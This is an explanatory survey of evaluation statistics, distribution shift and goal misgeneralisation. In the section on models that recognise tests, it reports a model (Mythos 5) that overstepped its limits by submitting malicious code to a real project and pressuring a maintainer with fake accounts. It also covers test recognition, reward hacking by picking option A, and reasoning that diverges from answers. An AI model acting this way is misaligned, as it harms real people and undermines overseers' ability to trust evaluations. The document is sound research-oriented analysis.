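When a model fails some tests, clustered standard errors can account for related prompts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for language-model tests. If sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average of all n scores, the clustered standard error is

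(1/n) √( Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (sᵢ − s̄) )² )

where g runs over the groups. Adding up the deviations within a group before squaring them means that errors in the same direction accumulate. For 100 groups of 100 identical results and a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 under independence. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. At three times, the data are worth only a ninth as many independent tests. The method doesn't help when a model passes everything, because every deviation is then zero and so is the standard error.

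Running the same test several times also produces dependent results, and treating them as independent can make the uncertainty look too large or too small. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 runs. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The standard error for how much the score would change in another session on the same tasks is 1.0 point, while the formula for independent runs gives 1.75. For the agent's performance on new tasks of the same kind, the differences between tasks imply a standard error of at least 2.6 points for all 1,024 runs together, but the formula for independent runs gives only 1.2.

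An average score also doesn't show how often a model gets the same question right every time. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures this on elementary tasks, counting a model as reliable only if it succeeds on every repeated run and on closely related variants of a task. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five tries in a row right 86% of the time and twenty in a row 54%. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions, both figures are 97%.

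## Guarantees when deployment differs from training

Bounds that allow for dependent data still assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in training and testing. When the distributions differ, a well-known bound limits the error in use, but nobody can calculate it without correct answers for the inputs that users send. A system can also make the same-distribution assumption false by recognising tests or by making predictions that change what people do.

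### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider models that sort inputs into two classes, such as safe and unsafe. For every model h in a class of models H, they prove that

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Both errors are averages over a whole distribution, not a sample. The term ½d is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. The term λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single model in H achieves, and h* is that model.

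In deployment, h errs only where h* errs or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in deployment than in training. In training, they disagree only where one of them errs, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training errors. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in training and deployment.

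A developer can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. But λ includes an error rate in deployment, so measuring it requires correct answers from deployment. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about tax, and a new law reverses the answer to 20% of them. Users ask the same questions as before, so d is zero. But any single model gets each affected question wrong either before the change or after it, so λ is at least 0.2, and the developer can't detect this from the unlabelled questions.

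Researchers often assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to a given input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this assumption isn't enough to guarantee good performance in deployment. In a version of the paper's example, 1,000 deployment points and 1,000 training points alternate along a line, starting with a deployment point. The deployment points are all labeled 1, and the training points are all labeled 0. Each model in H is a threshold that assigns 1 to everything on its left and 0 to everything else.

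The training and deployment sets share no points, so no point's label changes between them. Every interval contains almost equal numbers of training and deployment points, so ½d is only 0.001. Each set has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. But the errors of the best single threshold on the two sets add up to 0.999, and any threshold that makes no mistakes in training gets at least 99.9% of the deployment points wrong.

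They prove that without labels from deployment, no learning method can guarantee success from covariate shift and only one of a small d or a small λ. A more flexible class of models can lower λ, because there are more candidates for h*, but it can also raise d. If H contains two models that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input, ½d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

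### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 0.01% of the distribution that tests are drawn from and 5% of inputs in deployment. There is a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) that 10,000 independent tests include no input of this kind. If they include none and the model passes them all, the developer sees a perfect score, but the failure rate in deployment is at least 5%.

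The rule for tests with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.03%. If the model handles everything else correctly, its failure rate is 0.01% on the test distribution, so the limit holds there, but its failure rate in use is 5%, more than a hundred times the limit. The domain-adaptation bound accounts for these failures. If H also contains a model that never errs, λ is zero. The two models disagree on 0.01% of test inputs and 5% of inputs in use, so ½d is at least 4.99 percentage points. Adding the 0.01% test failure rate brings the bound to at least 5%.

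A developer who knew both shares could count each test of this kind 500 times, which would make the estimated failure rate right on average. But with 10,000 tests, the estimate would be zero 37% of the time, 5% another 37% of the time, and 10% or more otherwise. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can greatly improve the model in one problem and badly damage it in another, even when the two problems look identical in the available data.

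Testing on inputs from actual use works far better here. A random sample of 100 would miss the problem only 0.6% of the time.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examine what happens when the two models' training data contain different shares of a minority group. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a photograph of a cow on sand belongs to a minority group.

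Let ηₗ be the minority's share in the labelled data that trained the teacher, ηᵤ its share in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and ηₜ its share in the tests. With plenty of data, and especially plenty of teacher labels, the errors beyond unavoidable noise are about

teacher: c ( p + (ηₜ − ηₗ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ² )

student: c ( 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(ηᵤ − ηₗ)μ_T + (ηₜ − ηᵤ)Ξμ_S‖² / σ² )

Here c grows with the noise in the original labels and shrinks with the number of those labels. The teacher has p − 1 features that describe the group, such as the background. The vectors μ_T and μ_S give the distance between the groups in the teacher's and student's features, σ² is the variance within a group, and Ξ measures how much the two models' group features overlap.

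When the features don't overlap, Ξ is zero and the student's error is c(1 + (ηᵤ − ηₗ)²‖μ_T‖²/σ²). If the shares in the two data sets are equal, this error is c, which is less than the teacher's error. If the shares are 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, and tests are split evenly, then by this formula the student does worse than the teacher once ‖μ_T‖²/σ² exceeds 12.5(p − 1). Liu and colleagues conclude that enough teacher labels always produce a gain when the shares are equal, but may not when they differ.

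The first claim needs another condition, because ‖Ξμ_S‖ can be larger than ‖μ_T‖. Suppose the teacher's one group feature doesn't capture the difference between the groups, and the student's is at 45 degrees to both the teacher's feature and the direction that separates the groups. If neither data set contains the minority and all the tests do, the teacher's error is 2c and the student's is c(1.5 + m²/4), where m is the distance between the groups divided by σ. The student therefore does worse once m exceeds about 1.4. If the tests have the same minority share as both data sets, the formula never gives the student a larger error than the teacher.

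The example with 40% and 10% has a different problem. The formula counts only the variance within each group, but mixing two groups adds variance between them. When the groups are very far apart, a teacher with one group feature in effect learns each group separately, with an error of c divided by that group's share of the labelled data. A student whose features don't register the groups averages what the teacher learned, weighted by the shares in its own data. This gives the following errors:

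| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Tests | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | Half minority | 2.08c | 1.38c |
| 10% | 10% | Majority only | 1.11c | 1.00c |
| 10% | 50% | Majority only | 1.11c | 2.78c |

In the first row, the student wins even though the formula predicted a loss. Unequal shares can still remove the gain, as in the last row.

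The experiments support the broader claim that a mismatch between the teacher's and student's data hurts performance. Liu and colleagues used five pre-trained vision models as teachers and students, training only the final layer of each. They tested them on four image data sets in which the minority's original share was between 0 and 5%. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students did better as the minority's share in their own data rose towards one half. When the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four data sets if the student's data had the same imbalance, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

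The proposed fix trains the student as usual, keeps the examples on which it is most confident, and retrains it on those with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. It requires no group labels and raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the data sets. All three exceptions combined an unbalanced teacher with balanced data for the student. In that setting, the confidence filter tends to discard minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's.

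### Models that recognise tests

A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Suppose H contains one model that always behaves well and another that behaves well only in tests. The two never disagree in testing, but they may always disagree in use. In that case ½d is 1, and running more tests of the same kind does not tighten the bound.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

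In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models considered in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting tests.

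A hypothetical model that passes 300 independent tests has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 passes show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases is about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the tests set no upper limit on that rate.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may attack a target because it has identified the target as fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. But models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated during the original incident, and OpenAI found signs that a model took its situation to be a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment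 traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has called the situation simulated.

Anthropic also looks for test recognition in its models' internal activity. It found signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. More realistic tests can reduce test recognition. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from deployment data.

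### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on the data that it brings about:

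PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying θ. Retraining on data from D(θ) then returns the same model.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.
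- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in θ or in the data.
- Changing θ by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times that amount, and ε < γ/β. The shift is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for all its customers. If the bank predicted 0%, 5% of customers would default, and each percentage point in the prediction adds ε percentage points to the actual rate. Retraining replaces a prediction of θ% with (5 + εθ)%. For squared error, γ/β is 1. With ε = 0.5, a first prediction of 5% becomes 7.5%, then 8.75%, and approaches 10%. With ε = 1.2, the prediction keeps growing until everyone defaults.

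The stable prediction of 10% is accurate, but it has doubled the default rate. Stability also doesn't guarantee the lowest performative risk. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-tossing example, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is correct once the prediction has had its effect. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83%, and heads then comes up 77% of the time. Overstating the probability lowers the risk because it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

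Retraining can also fail to converge. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers fill it, and if it predicts a jam, they stay away, so an app that retrains on the latest outcome could alternate between the two predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this can happen if any one of the three conditions fails, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning. Large neural networks generally don't have strongly convex losses, so their convergence theorem doesn't cover retraining a language model on its users' reactions.

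The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. This excludes lasting changes in people, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

### Whether broad training data solves the problem

Developers can reply that most use is "in distribution", because language models learn from such varied text that most requests resemble something in training. This reply has a sound argument behind it, since a model that fails less than 0.1% of the time on every kind of input will fail less than 0.1% of the time overall, whatever the mix of inputs. The 5% failure rate in the earlier example required a kind of input on which the model always failed.

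But the argument requires separate evidence about each kind. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate for one kind. If a developer spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 1,000 kinds, each gets ten, and ten passes show only that the failure rate for that kind is below about 26%. Someone also has to list the kinds, and a new use may combine them in an unfamiliar way.

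The defence would be stronger if failure rates didn't depend on how common a kind of request is, how long the task is, or whether the use became common only after training. Evidence that a model handles the same facts differently in different kinds of task would weaken it.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a difference of this last kind. They recreated the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they don't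 know enough about its training to check.

They also suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. In that case, long tasks were in distribution and training itself reinforced the wrong behaviour, so more data of the same kind might make the problem worse. Even training that rewards only the right behaviour can leave it unclear which goal a model has learned, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

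## Goal misgeneralisation and the fixed training distribution

When two goals call for the same actions in nearly every training situation, rewarding one also rewards the other. An agent can then earn almost full reward in training but competently pursue the wrong goal after deployment, even though every reward it received was correct. Theories of this problem usually assume that training situations come from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, training for high average reward can leave the wrong goal in place if the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. In theory, a training process that keeps looking for the agent's failures avoids this, and in most experiments it needs fewer situations that separate the goals. When training has several stages, an agent's final goals also depend on what it learned first.

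### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, though the levels varied. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

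Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement reduced it further.

The size of the effect is hard to measure because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters. Watching the agent was more informative. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

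Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin missed it slightly less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

More than one wrong goal can fit the same training data. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. "Reach the wall" and "move right" had both predicted reward perfectly in training, and each part of the agent had learned a different one.

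In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a model misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but behaves as though it had some other goal. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten dialogues in which it had to request the values of two unknown variables and then evaluate an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering. In all ten examples, a question had come before the answer.

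### How rare levels let the wrong goal through

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training permits this. They call each version of an environment a level, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. For a true goal and a proxy goal, they define two kinds of level:

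- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theory assumes only that it finds one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

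Their first theorem is that if α is at most ε, some policy meets this training standard but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than βC short of the best true return.

The proof constructs such a policy level by level, which is possible because a policy can observe which level it is in. The policy pursues the proxy in every level, losing nothing in non-distinguishing levels and more than C in each distinguishing level. No loss can exceed 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in each of a share β of levels.

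Suppose ε = 0.05, α = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.02 in training, within the tolerance, but more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 in deployment.

Raising α helps, but more slowly than one might hope. In this example, a policy that pursues the proxy in every distinguishing level loses more than 0.8α in training, so the training standard excludes it once α reaches 6.25%. A policy that goes wrong in only some of those levels can still pass. If the distinguishing levels in training and deployment come from the same distribution, the standard guarantees only that the deployment loss is at most εβ/α, which is 0.475 at α = 10%.

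### Training where the agent does worst

A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest expected regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels, an objective called minimax expected regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels where doing so causes high regret. The training distribution therefore changes with the agent's weaknesses instead of staying fixed.

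Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best on this objective has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of the available levels. Since a policy can observe its level, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret can't exceed ε however often each level occurs. With ε = 0.05, the policy whose regret is above 0.8 in distinguishing levels fails this standard, however rare those levels were in the original distribution.

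The same ε is a stricter standard here than in the first theorem. An average loss of 0.05 allows complete failure in 5% of levels, but a worst-case loss of 0.05 allows it in none. Part of the second guarantee therefore comes from assuming that training succeeds at a harder task.

The theorem also assumes that the developer can include distinguishing levels in training and that the reward is correct in them. The developer need not know which levels these are or what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be wrong in practice, since designers are most likely to misspecify it in rare situations. If the adversary doesn't find the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

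Choosing the levels with the highest regret would work better than choosing those with the lowest return. An adversary that minimises return could pick mazes in which the cheese is unreachable, where every policy gets zero and the agent learns nothing about which goal to pursue. Regret in such mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by picking them.

### Experiments in small mazes

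Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments in which a mouse moves through a maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from zero to 10%, with 100% as a further comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only. Standard training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average return, needed different shares to produce the intended goal:

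| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on the proxy goal in the test levels, so they were still capable but had misgeneralised their goal. Training for much longer helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish, as expected if longer training lowers ε.

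The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. Another, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random edits to stored ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share standard training needed.

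The methods' performance depended on how they estimated regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. When the researchers calculated that return exactly, using an algorithm that solves the maze, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every share above zero that they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Such a solver is unlikely to exist for a realistic task, so the practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in a level.

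With that estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate of the best possible return there is too low, and so is the estimated regret. The adversary then does not select the levels that would have corrected the agent. The theorem is still correct, but its conclusion failed here because the method could not find the worst levels.

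### Training distributions that change

Even when the distribution of levels is fixed, the process within each level may not be stationary, so early steps may not be representative of later ones. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after most monsters had gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

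An agent can also change its own training distribution. In Tree Gridworld, an agent gets a reward for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are left. While the agent is clumsy, chopping faster always brings more reward, so all its experience favours the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it becomes skilled, it clears nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the environment so that trees could not regrow once none were left, the agent chopped them all down and could not recover.

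Developers of language models also deliberately change the training distribution by training in stages with different data and rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small version of this. They trained 108 agents in mazes to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one training stage and 96 had two, usually with a different goal in the second. Each maze contained only the goal object, so nothing in a stage showed whether the agent should seek red things, crosses or only red crosses.

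Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training on single objects did not require this. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted its preferred object in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. This figure does not measure how well one can predict those preferences from the training.

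Goals from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond valued red more after it then trained on a red cross, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

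### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It gives an object with features φ the value

v(φ) = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. The vector w contains ten numbers that change during training. The matrix S, which is the same for every agent, describes how strongly the agents learn each feature and how learning one affects another. An agent facing only its goal object pursues it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

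The model simulates each training stage by adjusting w to raise this probability, with an extra term of weight τ that keeps the probability from reaching certainty. If a stage runs to completion, it stops when the goal's value is 1/τ. The new w is then

w + [ (1/τ − v(φ)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

where v(φ) is the value that the goal had at the start of the stage. This is the smallest change to w that gives the goal its required value. The next stage starts from the new w, so it inherits whatever it has no need to change.

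A simplified case reproduces the main findings. Suppose w starts at zero, τ is 1, and S treats all features equally and separately. Training on a red cross has to give the object a value of 1, so it gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 0.5, so the red cross is already worth 0.5. Training on the red cross then only has to add 0.25 to each of its features.

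| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond shape | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value through the second stage, the value of red rises, and the cross gets half the value it would have had without the first stage. Swapping the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. If the objects were a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order.

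The matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their data adds differences between the features. If training starts from zero, the matrix implies that training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the object's value in its shape, while training on a red diamond puts slightly more than half in its colour.

The full model has 57 parameters fitted across 298 agents, some of which were trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded from the comparison. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28% and 71.69%, respectively. These scores come from the data used for fitting, but the model's error was almost the same on training histories left out of the fit. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted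 the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

Predictions that ignored the order of the stages were only slightly worse overall, with scores of 87.10% and 78.58%. Knowing everything an agent has trained on therefore matters much more for these predictions than knowing the order, although the order has a large effect in some cases. All the agents used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history, so the fitted numbers may not apply elsewhere.

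### When training never separates the goals

Some training distributions contain no distinguishing levels, so α is zero. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a set of training distributions ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every distribution in the set. They consider training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if the training distributions are ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the different goal outside those distributions.

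They apply this to honesty. Suppose an AI system learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and every label is right. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" then give the same answers throughout training, but they differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, a training method that does not favour one optimal agent over another may produce one that imitates the engineer instead of reporting what it believes.

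A companion theorem assumes that the engineer makes mistakes in training and that the system can learn to predict them. Every optimal agent is then dishonest, because only imitating the engineer, mistakes included, gets full reward. If the training labels contain no mistakes, dishonesty is possible but not certain.

Searching for high-regret levels doesn't help if both goals are optimal in every available level, but it can help if the search can create new levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even with α at zero when ACCEL's edits could move the cheese away from the proxy location. Generating more code would not solve the engineer's problem, because the engineer would still reward wrong answers on the subtle cases. A developer could plant faults and so know the right labels, but planted faults may differ from the ones that matter.

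Extra information from outside the rewards can also resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method used unlabelled images from CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins to generate two reward functions. In effect, one rewarded reaching the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them. After further training on the chosen function, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both goals without a human choice.

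### Possible goals and likely goals

Neither impossibility result gives the probability that an agent will learn the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their first theorem describes only what is possible. The same argument shows that training permits a policy that stands still in every rare level, and a policy with the intended goal always meets the training standard too. Friedl and colleagues' result depends on the training method not favouring any agent over others that do equally well. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that no method based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

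Real learning methods have inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation to depend mostly on these biases, because the other requirements, a varied training environment and a proxy that predicts reward, are easy to meet. They think agents are more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent reward. Shah and colleagues add that chance also matters, for example through the random starting values of a network's weights.

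The maze experiments support this view. Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish have nearly the same formal structure, but standard training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels in the first. The share α alone does not explain the difference. Going to a corner may be easier to learn than going to a dish, or training may have come closer to the optimum in one environment than in the other.

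Even the direction of a bias can vary between set-ups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. In both training environments, either feature could have identified the goal, so a theorem about the environment alone could not have predicted either result.

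A learner's starting point can also affect which behaviour training favours. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simple mixture of fixed behaviours, that reward-based training shifts weight towards those that score best in training and, among equally good ones, increases the lead of whichever already has the most weight. In CoinRun, the learner consistently misgeneralised across several training runs.

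### Evidence from language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of CoinRun for *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward either by solving the problem or by simply picking A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

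The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept high accuracy under the same rewards. Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than some models that adopted the shortcut less, so size alone doesn't explain which models learned it.

Several models could still do the maths. A language-model judge found that in 66% of cases, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. A simpler check, comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found this in only 19% of cases, so the exact rate is uncertain. The first stage of training may also have favoured the shortcut, because it asked for a letter with no reasoning, which makes picking A much easier than solving the problem.

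The habit spread to other subjects and sometimes outlasted further training. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on maths problems with shuffled answers. Some lost the habit, but two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the habit's persistence resembles that of early goals in Brown and Young's mazes.

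Commercial models' training data contain less obvious accidental patterns of the same kind. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for behaviour that appears in the wrong context and found examples in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

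The cause is easier to establish in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its training data. About 250 examples trained it to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 then also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The examples were equally consistent with rejecting false claims and with rejecting any question in this form. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the false examples, or added true ones with correct answers, the models rejected fewer true claims. Like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, the true examples distinguished the two rules because each rule led to a different answer.

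Later reinforcement learning did not always remove such patterns. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths data. Many answers in that dataset used a programming tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions made the finished model try to use the tool about 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, even though later training had rewarded it for correct answers to maths problems.

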